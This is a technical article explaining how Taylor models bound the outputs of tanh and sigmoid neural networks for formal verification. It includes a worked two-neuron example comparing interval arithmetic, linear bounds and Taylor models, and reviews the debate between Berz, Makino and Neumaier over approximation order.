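# Taylor models for bounding neural networks with smooth activations

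## What a Taylor model is and why networks need one

A Taylor model is a polynomial and an interval that together enclose a function over a given box. At every point in the box, the function's value equals the polynomial's value plus some number from the interval. Martin Berz and Kyoko Makino, physicists at Michigan State University, developed the method in the 1990s to compute the motion of particles in accelerators with guaranteed error bounds. Researchers in formal verification, which proves properties of programs and machines mathematically, have since applied it to neural networks, mostly those that control physical systems.

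The task is to take a trained network f and a box X of possible inputs, with one interval for each input variable, and compute an interval guaranteed to contain f(x) for every x in X. The box might represent sensor error or uncertainty about where a vehicle starts. If every value in the computed interval is safe, the network is safe on the whole box. Testing a million sample inputs can't establish this, because the box contains infinitely many others. If the interval includes an unsafe value, the result is inconclusive. The network may really produce that value, or the bound may just be loose, which is why tight bounds matter so much.

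The networks covered here are feedforward, meaning they pass numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer takes a vector y, computes the pre-activations z = Wy + b, where W is the weight matrix and b the bias vector, and applies an activation function σ to each entry of z. Two common smooth activations are the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1, and tanh, which rises from −1 to 1. Most verification research concerns the ReLU, max(0, z), which consists of two straight pieces. According to *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024), the leading methods rely so heavily on the structure of ReLU that they are inapplicable, or at least inefficient, for tanh and sigmoid. Because a tanh network doesn't split into finitely many linear cases as a ReLU network does, a verification method has to bound its curvature.

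### Interval arithmetic and its two weaknesses

Interval arithmetic, which Ramon Moore turned into a tool for guaranteed computation in the 1960s, takes the least computation of any way to bound a network. It replaces each number with an interval and each operation with a rule on endpoints. The sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a + c, b + d]. Their product runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd. An increasing function such as tanh maps [a, b] to [tanh a, tanh b]. Applying these rules layer by layer gives an interval that is guaranteed to contain every possible output but is usually much wider than the true range.

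One reason is the dependency problem, which arises because interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as an independent quantity. For x in [0, 1], x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic computes [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov, 2005) gives a less trivial example, x/(1 + x) on [1, 2]. Its range is [1/2, 2/3], but interval arithmetic returns [1/3, 1]. Rewriting the function as 1 − 1/(1 + x), where x occurs once, gives the exact range. Nobody can rewrite a neural network that way, because every input goes to every neuron of the first layer and every later neuron mixes the results again. If two hidden neurons both compute tanh(x) and the output subtracts one from the other, the output is 0 for every input, but on [0, 1] interval arithmetic gives about [−0.762, 0.762].

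The other reason is the wrapping effect, which arises even when no formula repeats a variable. Neher and colleagues illustrate it with the map that sends (x, y) to (√2/2)·(x + y, y − x), a rotation by 45 degrees. It turns the square with sides [0, √2] into a tilted square with corners (0, 0), (1, −1), (2, 0) and (1, 1). Interval arithmetic can only represent boxes with sides parallel to the axes, so it returns [0, 2] × [−1, 1], which has twice the area. The next step starts from this larger box. After eight rotations, the original square is back where it began, but the area of the box has grown by a factor of 2⁸ = 256. A network's weight matrices mix coordinates in much the same way, once per layer.

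### The pair and its arithmetic

A Taylor model of a function f on a box X is a pair (p, I) of a polynomial p and an interval I such that f(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in X. I is called the remainder interval, and the order of the model is the maximum total degree allowed for p.

The polynomial alone would guarantee nothing. Makino (1998), in *Rigorous Analysis of Nonlinear Motion in Particle Accelerators*, gives a drastic example: the function exp(−1/x²), with the value 0 at x = 0, has all its derivatives equal to zero there. Its Taylor polynomial at 0 is the constant 0 at every order, and agrees with the function at that single point. What makes the approximation rigorous is a bound on the error, and the usual source of one is the theorem that Conrad, in *The Remainder in Taylor Series*, credits to Lagrange in 1797. If T is the Taylor polynomial of f of degree n at the point a, then

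f(x) − T(x) = f⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾(c) · (x − a)ⁿ⁺¹ / (n + 1)!

for some c between a and x. The theorem does not identify c, but c lies in a known interval, so a bound on the derivative over that interval bounds the error. For eˣ on [−ln 2, ln 2], with a = 0 and n = 2, the error is x³eᶜ/6. Since |x| is at most 0.694 and eᶜ at most 2, the error stays below 0.112 in absolute value. This gives the Taylor model 1 + x + x²/2 + [−0.112, 0.112]. A similar argument for cos x gives 1 − x²/2 + [0, 0.010].

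Adding two Taylor models means adding the polynomials and adding the intervals. Multiplication takes more care, because the product of two polynomials of order n can have degree 2n. One keeps the terms up to degree n and moves the rest into the remainder, a step called truncation. Write Int(p) for an interval that contains all values of p over the box, and pₑ for the terms of p₁p₂ above the order. The remainder of the product is then

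Int(p₁)·I₂ + Int(p₂)·I₁ + I₁·I₂ + Int(pₑ).

Neher and colleagues multiply the two models above to enclose eˣ cos x. The polynomials give

(1 + x + x²/2)(1 − x²/2) = 1 + x − x³/2 − x⁴/4.

The two quadratic terms have cancelled, which is the point of carrying polynomials around. At order 2 the last two terms go, and contribute [−0.167, 0.167] and [−0.058, 0]. Over the box, 1 + x + x²/2 lies in [0.547, 1.934] and 1 − x²/2 in [0.759, 1]. Multiplying each range by the other factor's remainder gives [0, 0.020] and [−0.112, 0.112], and the product of the two remainders adds at most 0.002 on either side. The result is 1 + x + [−0.339, 0.301]. (Neher and colleagues print [−0.295, 0.485], because one line of their calculation has 0.1 in place of 0.010.)

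On a box this wide, the new Taylor model gives a looser bound than plain interval arithmetic. It bounds eˣ cos x by about [−0.04, 2.00], whereas interval arithmetic gives [0.38, 2] and the true range is [0.38, 1.54]. On the narrower box [−0.07, 0.07], the Taylor model gives the tighter bound. Its remainder falls to about ±0.00024, and its bound has a width of 0.1405, against 0.1424 for interval arithmetic and 0.1398 for the true range. *Taylor forms* (Neumaier, 2002), a critical review of the method, concludes more generally that over sufficiently wide boxes a Taylor model usually overestimates a lot and may do worse than naive interval evaluation. Neumaier considers the method best suited to complicated functions whose variables are uncertain by up to a few percent, in certain cases more.

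Neumaier's second reservation is about range bounding, the computation of Int(p). A Taylor model reduces bounding a complicated function to bounding a polynomial, but the polynomial can also have a dependency problem. For example, evaluating x − x² term by term on [0, 1] gives [−1, 1], though the true range is [0, 1/4]. The remainder interval shrinks roughly as the box width to the power n + 1, but with term-by-term evaluation the excess width of the final bound shrinks only as the square of the box width, whatever the model's order. A high order is therefore of little use unless the polynomial is bounded more carefully.

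Composition with a smooth function φ uses Taylor's theorem once more. Suppose (p, I) encloses g, and φ(g) is wanted. Pick an expansion point m in the middle of g's range and set h = g − m. Then

φ(g) = φ(m) + φ′(m)h + … + φ⁽ⁿ⁾(m)hⁿ/n! + error,

where the terms before the error are sums and products of Taylor models, which the rules above already handle. The error term goes into the remainder. Makino works through 1/x + x on [1.9, 2.1] at order 3. With h = x − 2 she obtains 2.5 + 0.75h + 0.125h² − 0.0625h³ plus a remainder of [0, 0.00000404]. The resulting bound is 0.149879 wide, and the true range 0.149875. Interval arithmetic gives 0.250, and Makino calculates that one would have to cut the domain into about 24,000 pieces to match the Taylor model that way. She concedes that cleverer interval methods need far fewer.

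The error bound for φ has to hold over the whole range of g, not just the domain of x. Neher and colleagues give an example where it doesn't, inserting the model of cos x into a model of eˣ whose remainder, ±0.112, was computed for arguments in [−ln 2, ln 2]. Because cos x goes up to 1, outside that interval, the composed model yields [2.339, 2.662] at x = 0, which misses the true value e ≈ 2.718. Computing the error bound on [−1, 1] makes the enclosure valid again, but its remainder grows from about ±0.16 to about ±0.50.

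Rounding errors go into the remainder as well. Suppose a computer stores four decimal digits and has to add x and 0.3333x for x in [−1, 1]. The exact coefficient is 1.3333 and the stored one is 1.333, so the difference is 0.0003x, which is at most 0.0003 in absolute value. The program widens the remainder by ±0.0003 and keeps the rounded coefficient. COSY INFINITY, the beam physics code of Berz's group, handles rounding this way. An older implementation by Jean-Pierre Eckmann and colleagues stored each coefficient as a narrow interval. Neumaier found no convincing evidence that floating-point coefficients were an essential improvement over interval ones.

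### How a layer is processed

These operations can propagate a Taylor model through a network. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2021) describe the procedure for a single layer in their paper on *POLAR*, a tool for networks that control physical systems. Each input variable xᵢ starts as its own Taylor model, with the polynomial xᵢ and the remainder [0, 0].

A layer first applies its affine map, which makes each neuron's pre-activation a weighted sum of Taylor models plus a bias. The polynomials combine with the same weights. This does not raise their degree, so nothing has to be truncated. The remainders combine by interval arithmetic, so their widths add up, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight.

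Next, range bounding turns the Taylor model of the pre-activation into an interval [l, u], with midpoint m and half-width r. The program expands the activation σ in a Taylor polynomial q of order k at m. By Lagrange's formula, the error of q on [l, u] is at most M·rᵏ⁺¹/(k + 1)!, where M is the largest absolute value of the (k + 1)st derivative of σ on that interval. The third derivative of tanh never exceeds 2 in absolute value, so for tanh at order 2 the error is at most r³/3 (for the sigmoid, r³/48). The tanh bound is 0.0053 for a pre-activation with half-width 0.25 and 0.042 for one with half-width 0.5. At half-width 2 it is 2.67, which is useless for a function whose values all lie between −1 and 1.

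Finally, the program inserts the Taylor model of the pre-activation into q, multiplies out, drops the terms above the chosen order, and adds the activation's error bound to the remainder. The result is a Taylor model of the neuron's output, which the next layer uses as input. After the last layer, the program bounds the range once more to get an interval for the network's output.

The polynomials of all neurons in all layers use the network's inputs as their variables, which lets the method keep track of shared inputs. In the example with two neurons that both compute tanh(x), the polynomials are identical and cancel, leaving only the two remainders. At order 2, the bound on [0, 1] is then about ±0.084 instead of ±0.762.

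Taylor models also help when the network is a controller. Huang and colleagues point out that methods that compute only an output range cannot track how the system's state depends on its starting point over many control steps. A Taylor model of the controller is still a function of the state, so one can substitute it into the equations of the physical system.

Interval arithmetic treats the remainders as independent of each other and of the inputs, so the dependency problem and the wrapping effect still affect them, on a smaller scale. If the remainders grow too much from layer to layer, the computation degenerates into an interval analysis, as Huang and colleagues put it. Preconditioning and shrink wrapping, techniques from the integration of differential equations, slow this growth but do not stop it.

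### Where the method comes from

Berz's group already had a technique, called differential algebra, for computing an accelerator's transfer map, the function that takes a particle's position and direction at one point of the machine to those at another. The technique produced a Taylor polynomial, typically with derivatives up to order ten in six variables. The polynomial was accurate but came without a bound on the remainder, which was a problem for questions such as whether a beam stays stable over a very large number of turns. *Verified Integration and Generation of Poincare Maps Using Taylor Models* (Berz, 1995) already used the name "Taylor models". Makino and Berz followed in 1996 with a paper on "remainder differential algebras", which combined the polynomials with intervals for the remainder.

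Two further papers addressed the two weaknesses of interval arithmetic. Berz and Makino (1998), in *Verified Integration of ODEs and Flows Using Differential Algebraic Methods*, enclosed the solutions of differential equations as functions of their initial conditions. Carrying the whole function from step to step, rather than a box, substantially reduced the wrapping effect, and they reported enclosures with up to thirteen correct digits. Makino and Berz (1999), in *Efficient Control of the Dependency Problem Based on Taylor Model Methods*, claimed that overestimation falls with a high power of the domain width, while computational effort rises only moderately with the number of variables. For final range bounds, that claim is subject to Neumaier's caveat about how one bounds the polynomial.

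Neumaier also disputes that Berz and his colleagues had the idea first. He traces it to Oscar Lanford, who used a Taylor arithmetic with error bounds in a computer-assisted proof around 1980, and to a detailed account by Eckmann, Koch and Wittwer in 1984. He says Berz and his colleagues studied the method independently and made it popular. Neural network researchers took both the method and its name from them.

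Makino's definition requires p to be the Taylor polynomial of the function, but later authors accept any polynomial as long as the interval covers its error, so the name has become a little misleading. *ReachNN* (2019) defines a Taylor model as just a polynomial and an interval, and uses Bernstein polynomials, which approximate a function from its values at equally spaced points. One reason was that a Taylor expansion needs derivatives, which a ReLU network lacks at its kinks. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, use Chebyshev expansions, which they fit to a whole interval rather than to its midpoint. They also explain that the choice of polynomial affects the width of the result but not its correctness, because the proof that the enclosure is valid uses only the bound on the error.

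### Linear bound propagation

The main alternative is linear bound propagation. For each neuron, it takes an interval [l, u] for the pre-activation and picks two straight lines, one below the activation everywhere on [l, u] and one above it. It then works backwards from the output, replacing each activation with its lower or upper line, depending on the sign of the weight in front, until only the network's inputs remain. This yields two linear functions of the inputs that bound the network's output from below and above. A linear function over a box takes its extreme values at corners, so the last step is exact and takes little computation. Shared inputs can cancel here too, as far as straight lines capture them, and each bound needs only one coefficient per input and a constant. The weakness is that straight lines can't follow the activation's curvature. With well-chosen lines, the gap between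 them shrinks as the square of the pre-activation interval's width, while the error of a second-order Taylor polynomial shrinks as the cube. A Taylor model of order 1 is similar to linear bound propagation, since a linear function plus an interval amounts to two parallel lines, but linear bound propagation may give its two lines different slopes.

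## A small tanh network bounded in three ways

Two hidden neurons are enough to compare interval arithmetic, linear bounds and Taylor models by hand. Take a network with one input x and two tanh neurons, with input weights 1 and 1/2, output weights 1 and −2, and no biases. It computes

y = tanh(x) − 2 tanh(x/2).

As x goes from −0.5 to 0.5, y falls steadily from 0.0277 to −0.0277, so its true range is ±0.0277, where ±a stands for the interval [−a, a]. The range is small because tanh(x) is close to x when x is close to 0. The first neuron adds roughly x to the output and the second subtracts roughly 2(x/2) = x, so the two nearly cancel.

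### Three bounds on the same box

Interval arithmetic gives ±0.4621 for the first neuron and ±0.2449 for the second. Doubling the second and subtracting it from the first gives ±0.952, which is about 34 times too wide. That range would be exact if the neurons had separate inputs, so that one could receive 0.5 while the other received −0.5.

Linear bounds do take the shared input into account. For S-shaped activations, *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) uses two parallel lines, one through each end of the curve on [l, u]. The lines enclose the curve as long as their slope is at most min(σ′(l), σ′(u)). The area between them shrinks as the slope grows, so the best slope is that minimum. The paper's verifier, DeepZ, represents each neuron's value as a linear expression in shared variables, plus one new variable for the gap between the lines. For a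 network with one hidden layer, this gives the same result as carrying the lines backwards from the output.

The slope of tanh is 0.786 at both ends of [−0.5, 0.5], and tanh(x) lies in 0.786x ± 0.069 on that interval. The second neuron's pre-activation only covers [−0.25, 0.25], where the slope at the ends is 0.940, so 2 tanh(x/2) lies in 0.940x ± 0.020. Subtracting the second range from the first gives −0.154x ± 0.089, and therefore a bound of ±0.166.

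For the Taylor model of order 3, the polynomial of tanh at 0 is x − x³/3. The fourth-degree term of tanh is zero, so this is also its Taylor polynomial of degree 4, and Lagrange's formula applies with the fifth derivative. That derivative never exceeds 16 in absolute value, which limits the error to 16|x|⁵/120 = 2|x|⁵/15. The two neurons and their difference are then

tanh(x) ∈ x − x³/3 ± 0.00417,

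2 tanh(x/2) ∈ x − x³/12 ± 0.00026,

y ∈ −x³/4 ± 0.00443.

The cubic term is at most 0.03125 in absolute value on this box, so the bound is ±0.0357.

Both polynomials are expansions in x at the same point, and the input weight 1/2 cancels the factor 2. The coefficient of x is therefore 1 in both, and the subtraction removes the linear terms. DeepZ's linear expressions also share the variable x, but their slopes, 0.786 and 0.940, depend on the width of each neuron's interval. Subtracting the expressions leaves a term −0.154x, although y has slope 0 at the origin. Most of the gain comes from the linear terms. A Taylor model of order 1, which encloses both tanh(x) and 2 tanh(x/2) in x plus an interval, already gives ±0.052.

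Lines can give a tighter bound than ±0.166. Singh and colleagues only consider lines that keep each neuron's own range at [σ(l), σ(u)]. Dropping that condition and using the narrowest pair of parallel lines gives slopes of about 0.943 and 0.985 and a bound on y of ±0.033, slightly tighter than the cubic Taylor model's. However, the range for the first neuron alone is looser, at ±0.481 instead of ±0.462. A comparison between the two methods therefore depends heavily on how the linear method chooses its lines.

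### How fast the error shrinks

Halving the box to [−0.25, 0.25] changes the results. The excess in the last column is the half-width of the bound minus the half-width of the true range.

| Method | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−0.25, 0.25] | Excess shrinks by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| True range | ±0.0277 | ±0.0038 | |
| Interval arithmetic | ±0.952 | ±0.494 | 1.9 |
| Parallel lines, as in DeepZ | ±0.166 | ±0.0236 | 6.9 |
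| Taylor model, order 3 | ±0.0357 | ±0.0040 | 31 |

On a box [−r, r], the excess of interval arithmetic is exactly 2 tanh(r), so it roughly halves when r does. The true range shrinks much faster, like r³/4, so the interval bound is 130 times too wide on the smaller box, a larger ratio than before. The DeepZ lines stay about six times too wide however small the box gets, because both their bound and the true range shrink as r³. The Taylor model's excess comes from the fifth-degree error term, so halving r reduces it by a factor of nearly 2⁵ = 32. Its bound goes from 29% too wide to 7% too wide, and becomes narrower than the ±0.0044 given by the narrowest parallel lines.

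A line fits tanh unusually well on boxes centred at 0, because the second derivative is zero there. Elsewhere the gap between the lines shrinks only as the square of the width. For example, half the gap falls by a factor of 4, from 0.0460 on [0.25, 0.75] to 0.0116 on [0.375, 0.625]. The error of the cubic Taylor polynomial shrinks as the fourth power away from 0, instead of the fifth. Neumaier warns against tests with a fixed midpoint for this reason, and programs that split boxes cannot keep the midpoint fixed. In his definition, a method has approximation order s if the computed interval is wider than the true range by at most a constant times εˢ on every box of width ε, wherever the box lies.

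*Convergence analysis of Taylor models and McCormick-Taylor models* (2012) proves the general result that a Taylor model of order q converges with order at least q + 1 under mild assumptions. The proof tracks the error through additions, multiplications and compositions, and numerical examples confirm that the rate is sharp. The paper also covers bounding the remainder with McCormick relaxations, which are a convex function below the original and a concave function above it. These relaxations can tighten the bounds, but they don't raise the order in general.

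The order matters most when a verifier fails to prove a property and has to split the box. Interval arithmetic has to cut [−0.5, 0.5] into 100 equal pieces to match the cubic model's ±0.0357. With two inputs, the same fineness takes 10,000 pieces. Higher orders also help with the cluster effect, as it is known in optimization. When a program searches for a function's minimum by splitting boxes, many small boxes pile up around the minimizer because the bounds there are too loose to discard them. Neumaier, citing an analysis by Kearfott and Du, says this is unavoidable with methods of less than third order. At second order, the number of leftover boxes hardly depends on their size, but it grows exponentially with the number of variables.

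### Bounding the polynomial

The ranking is different for the first neuron alone. Because tanh(x) is increasing and x occurs in it once, interval arithmetic gives its exact range on [−0.5, 0.5], which is ±0.462. The cubic Taylor model is x − x³/3 ± 0.00417. Bounding each term separately gives ±(0.5 + 0.0417 + 0.0042), or ±0.546, which is 18% too wide. The Taylor model introduces a dependency problem because x occurs in it twice. At x = 0.5 the cubic term reduces the value, but term-by-term evaluation treats x and x³ as independent and adds their sizes.

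Little of this comes from the remainder. The polynomial x − x³/3 increases on the box, so its endpoint values, ±0.4583, give its exact range. Adding the remainder widens the bound to ±0.4625, which is almost the true range.

In the two-neuron network, bounding the polynomial term by term caused no overestimate at order 3, because only one term was left. At order 5, the model of y is −x³/4 + x⁵/8 with a remainder of ±0.00043. Bounding this model term by term gives ±0.0356, practically the same as the cubic model. Using the polynomial's exact range instead gives ±0.0278, against a true range of ±0.0277, so the whole benefit of the higher order depends on how the polynomial's range is bounded.

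Writing the polynomial in nested (Horner) form reduces the number of multiplications. For tanh this gives x(1 + x(0 + x(−1/3))), which plain interval arithmetic again bounds by ±0.546, including the remainder. A program that treats x · x as a square, which can't be negative, can use x(1 − x²/3) and get ±0.504. Neumaier points out that Horner form, like term-by-term evaluation, is limited to second order on narrow boxes. Both work well when the linear terms dominate, but once the box is wide enough for the quadratic terms to dominate, the repeated variables cause noticeable overestimation.

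Makino's 1998 thesis outlines the linear dominated bounder, a better procedure for cases where the linear part dominates. Suppose the linear part has slope c, and all the other terms, including the remainder, vary within an interval of width d. At a distance t from the end of the box where the linear part is largest, the linear part has fallen by |c|t, and the other terms can offset at most d of that fall. The maximum must therefore lie within d/|c| of that end. The program discards the rest of the box, expands the polynomial about the new midpoint, and repeats. For the model of tanh, c = 1 and d = 0.0917, so the maximum lies in [0.408, 0.5]. Expanding about the midpoint of this interval gives an upper bound of 0.4635, and one more round gives 0.4625. With several variables, the program does this for each coordinate, and a similar process improves the lower bound.

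In an example by Neumaier, this procedure stalls at once on the function −x₁² − … − xₙ² over the box [0.1h, 1.1h]ⁿ, for n > 2. The slope in each coordinate at the midpoint has absolute value 1.2h. If the program multiplies deviations as independent intervals, each squared term contributes ±0.25h², so d is 0.5nh² and d/|c| is about 0.42nh. For n = 3 this exceeds the box's width h, so the program can't discard anything. If the program recognizes squares, the procedure stalls from n = 5 on. The overestimation is then of order h², however small h is. Neumaier concludes that Taylor models with this bounder do not reach third order, and that success in one or two dimensions can be very misleading.

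Makino also suggested computing the exact range of the linear and quadratic terms together and using intervals only for the higher ones. This does give third order, but finding the extreme values of a quadratic function on a box is hard because they can occur in the interior, on any face, or at a corner. According to Neumaier, a procedure by Kearfott solves up to 3ⁿ linear systems for n variables, or 59,049 for ten inputs, though it may be much faster on average. Neumaier doubts that any simple method can do better in general. Vladik Kreinovich showed that bounding ranges with an error of order ε² on boxes of width ε is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

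Bernstein coefficients give another bound. One rescales the box to [0, 1] and writes a polynomial of degree n as a sum of the terms bₖ · C(n, k) · tᵏ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻ᵏ for k from 0 to n, where C(n, k) is the binomial coefficient. Without the factors bₖ, these terms are never negative and add up to 1 for every t in [0, 1]. The polynomial's value is therefore a weighted average of the coefficients bₖ and lies between the smallest and the largest. For x − x³/3 on [−0.5, 0.5], the coefficients are −0.4583, −0.2083, 0.2083 and 0.4583. The bound is exact here because the smallest and largest coefficients are the first and last, which always equal the polynomial's values at the ends of the box.

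The bound isn't always exact. For x − x² on [0, 1], whose true range is [0, 1/4], the Bernstein coefficients are 0, 1/2 and 0, so the bound is [0, 1/2]. This is much tighter than the [−1, 1] from term-by-term evaluation. Cutting the box in half makes the bound exact, because the coefficients become 0, 1/4 and 1/4 on the left half and their mirror image on the right. Neumaier notes that a Taylor–Bernstein method by Nataraj and Kotecha bounds the range with the full order of the Taylor model, which is one more than the degree of the polynomial. The computation per split grows with the number of possible terms, which restricts the method to problems where the degree or the number of variables is small.

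A simpler remedy for tanh(x) is to compute both the interval bound and the Taylor bound and intersect them. Both contain the true range, so their intersection does too. Althoff, Grebenyuk and Kochdumper (2018), in *Implementation of Taylor models in CORA 2018*, tested a combination of interval arithmetic and Taylor models and found it faster and more accurate than Taylor models alone. In a network, the tighter range matters before the output, because bounding each layer requires a range for its pre-activations. If another tanh neuron takes tanh(x) as its input, tightening the range from ±0.546 to ±0.462 reduces the fifth-power error bound from 0.0065 to 0.0028.

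### When Taylor models help

These results depend strongly on the network's output weights. If the weight −2 is changed to +2, both terms of y = tanh(x) + 2 tanh(x/2) increase with x, so interval arithmetic gives the exact range, ±0.952, even though x occurs twice. The cubic Taylor model gives ±0.9523 if its polynomial is bounded exactly and ±1.057 if it is bounded term by term.

This agrees with what Neumaier found for Taylor forms, his name for the whole family of such methods. They help when large terms cancel, and repeated variables alone are not enough. His example of cancellation is

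1/(1 + x) + 1/(1 − x) − 2/(1 − x²),

which is zero for every x between −1 and 1. On [−0.1, 0.1], interval arithmetic gives [−0.202, 0.222]. A centred form, which adds to the midpoint value an interval of slopes times the deviation from the midpoint, gives ±0.040. A Taylor form of order 3 gives about ±0.0002. (Neumaier's formula for the upper end of the interval result has a slip: it should be 2r/(1 − r) on [−r, r].)

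He contrasts this with 1/(1 − x) − 1/(2 − x), where x also occurs twice but less of the expression cancels. For small r, interval arithmetic on [−r, r] gives a half-width of about 1.25r and the centred form about 0.75r. The true half-width is also 0.75r to first order, so Taylor forms of any order can improve only the r² term. At r = 0.1, they give a bound about 8% narrower than the centred form does. Expanding (1 + x)⁴ loosens the bound. Interval arithmetic on the original formula is exact, while Horner form overestimates the width by 15% on [−0.1, 0.1].

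Even when terms cancel, a Taylor form may gain little if the Taylor coefficients decay slowly. Neumaier considers the average of sin(x), sin(2x), …, sin(nx). Over boxes with a half-width above 2π/n, the fast oscillations largely cancel, but a Taylor form would need very high powers to represent them. Large input weights in a network have a similar effect, since the coefficient of xᵏ in tanh(wx) contains the factor wᵏ. On boxes too wide for the series to converge, raising the order makes the bounds worse.

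Neumaier concludes that without cancellation the gain over centred forms is too slight to justify the much greater computation. He also suggests raising the order one step at a time, intersecting the results, and stopping when the bound no longer improves by at least a factor of 2.

Makino and Berz were more optimistic, saying that Taylor models can handle cases with a very significant dependency problem that conventional methods cannot treat at all. Later, in *Rigorous Reachability Analysis and Domain Decomposition of Taylor Models* (Berz and Makino, 2017), they listed as an advantage that the error from uncertain initial values has order n + 1 for a model of order n, rather than order 2 as in other methods. They also advised keeping the Taylor model representation until the very end, since leaving it earlier may lose the higher-order dependence. In the two-neuron network, converting the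 hidden neurons' outputs to intervals before subtracting them would bring back the ±0.952 bound.

Much of the disagreement about order arises because the two sides measure different things. A Taylor model encloses the function's value at each x to within the width of its remainder, which shrinks with a high power of the box's width. Neumaier accepts this and considers the method very accurate for tasks such as integrating a function over a box. His second-order limit applies to the range over the whole box. A verifier can use the high order as long as it keeps the model as a function, but it needs the range to check an output against a safety limit.

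The disagreement about dimension is harder to reconcile. In a 2001 paper, Hoefkens, Berz and Makino claimed that Taylor models "offer a cure for the dimensionality curse", the exponential growth of work with the number of variables. Neumaier points to early optimization tests by Kearfott and Arazyan, in which Taylor models seemed to do very little to delay that growth. These tests apparently used simple Horner evaluation, so they are weaker evidence about Taylor models with better range bounders.

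### What the remainders still lose

In the worked network, the polynomials account for the dependency between the neurons up to degree 3, but the remainders do not account for any of it. At x = 0.5, the polynomial for tanh(x) is too low by 0.00378 and the one for 2 tanh(x/2) by 0.00025. Subtracting the second neuron from the first leaves an actual error of +0.00353, while interval arithmetic adds the two error bounds to get ±0.00443. The actual error also has the opposite sign to −x³/4, so it brings the output closer to zero, from −0.0313 to −0.0277. The remainder interval must also allow for an error in the other direction, so the bound is ±0.0357.

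In *High-Order Dependency Free Range Bounding for Validated Global Optimization*, Berz and Makino claim that Taylor models largely suppress dependency even in the remainder, because each step computes its new remainder from the current polynomials. The claim is partly right. If the output y feeds another tanh neuron with weight 1, that neuron's pre-activation range is ±0.0357 rather than ±0.952, and the error bound for its cubic expansion is below 10⁻⁸ instead of 0.104. The cancellation in one layer makes the next layer's new error tiny, but the old remainder of ±0.0044 passes through almost unchanged.

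Neumaier shows how fast such an old remainder can grow over repeated steps. In his example, each step multiplies a vector of two numbers by the matrix with rows (6.2, −3.8) and (6.3, −3.7). The map is linear, so nothing is truncated and the only errors come from rounding. The matrix has eigenvalues 2 and 1/2, so in the long run deviations double at each step. The remainder intervals, however, grow according to the absolute values of the entries, and the matrix with rows (6.2, 3.8) and (6.3, 3.7) has largest eigenvalue 10. After ten steps, a deviation has grown by a factor on the order of 1,000 and the remainder by a factor of about ten billion. Neumaier therefore rejects Berz's claim that Taylor models without further measures achieve a "practical elimination of the wrapping effect". A layer's weight matrix acts on the remainders in the same way, so a higher order alone does not stop their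 growth in a deep network.

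## How degree and number of terms grow in a three-layer network

Composing two polynomials multiplies their degrees, so a Taylor model that keeps every term grows very quickly with depth. For example, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, verified a sigmoid controller with six inputs and three hidden layers of 64 neurons for an attitude control task. Suppose a program replaces each activation in a network of this size with a cubic polynomial and ignores the remainders for now.

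The affine step does not change the degree, but inserting a polynomial of degree m into a cubic gives degree 3m. The inputs have degree 1, so the three layers have degrees 3, 9 and 27. In general, L layers with activation polynomials of degree d give degree d^L. If the layers use different degrees, the final degree is their product. *NN2Poly* (2021), a method for turning a trained network into a polynomial, gives this rule and an example with four hidden layers and cubic expansions, which produce degree 3⁴ = 81.

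A product of powers of n variables whose exponents add up to at most k can be written as a row of k stars and n bars. The number of stars before the first bar is the exponent of x₁, the number between the first and second bars is the exponent of x₂, and so on. Stars after the last bar stand for unused degree. With two variables and k = 4, for example, ★|★★|★ stands for x₁x₂². Each arrangement of the n + k symbols corresponds to exactly one term, so a full polynomial of degree k in n variables has C(n + k, k) terms.

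| Inputs | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Order 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 406 |
| 6 | 7 | 28 | 84 | 210 | 1,107,568 |
| 12 | 13 | 91 | 455 | 1,820 | 3,910,797,436 |

With six inputs, the first hidden layer has 84 terms per neuron, the second 5,005 and the third 1,107,568. Truncating at order 3 keeps the number of terms per neuron at 84 in every layer.

Truncating at degree 3 loses little accuracy on narrow boxes. The error of a cubic activation polynomial already shrinks as the fourth power of the box's width, and so do the terms of degree 4 and above. Keeping those terms would not make the enclosure tighten at a faster rate. On wide boxes they can be large, and dropping them then reduces accuracy. Programs truncate after each multiplication, so they never build the polynomial of degree 27. According to Wang and colleagues, the basic layer-by-layer procedure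 takes time proportional to the number of layers if the order is fixed.

The formula does not depend on the number of neurons per layer. A single neuron that cubes a weighted sum of six inputs plus a bias produces all 84 terms, unless a weight or the bias is zero. Adding neurons changes the coefficients that the next layer receives but introduces no new kinds of term. Width still affects the amount of computation, because every neuron needs its own polynomial and every neuron in the next layer has to add them all up. *AMITE* (2020), which bounds wide networks using a different polynomial expansion of the activation, reports that a conventional Taylor model could not be used on its test network because of the network's size and its ReLU activations.

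### The cost of multiplying and composing

Multiplying two full cubics in six variables term by term takes 84² = 7,056 products of coefficients, most of which belong to terms of degree above 3. Truncation keeps a pair of terms only if their twelve exponents, six from each factor, add up to at most 3. By the same count as before, there are C(2n + k, k) such pairs, or C(15, 3) = 455.

The other 6,601 products only affect the remainder, and a program can bound them without computing each one. It can split both polynomials into parts of degree 0, 1, 2 and 3, bound each part by an interval, and multiply the intervals for the six pairs of parts whose total degree is above 3. This bound is looser than one computed from the collected terms, because it ignores any cancellation among the discarded products.

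*Fast Multivariate Power Series* gives an asymptotically faster multiplication algorithm, in which the number of operations is proportional to the number of terms, up to logarithmic factors. In six variables, the direct method takes only about five products per coefficient at order 3, which leaves little to save, but it would take about 3,500 at order 27.

To apply a cubic activation polynomial with coefficients c₀ to c₃, one can write it in nested form,

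c₀ + h(c₁ + h(c₂ + c₃h)),

where h is the polynomial of the pre-activation minus the expansion point. This takes two multiplications of polynomials, or 910 products of coefficients at order 3. The weighted sum before it takes more, because a neuron with 64 incoming connections multiplies 64 polynomials of 84 terms by a weight, which is 5,376 products. (If the program does form every discarded product, the activation takes about 14,000 and becomes the more expensive step.) Without truncation, a neuron in the third layer would have a pre-activation with 5,005 terms, and the same two multiplications would take about 700 million products.

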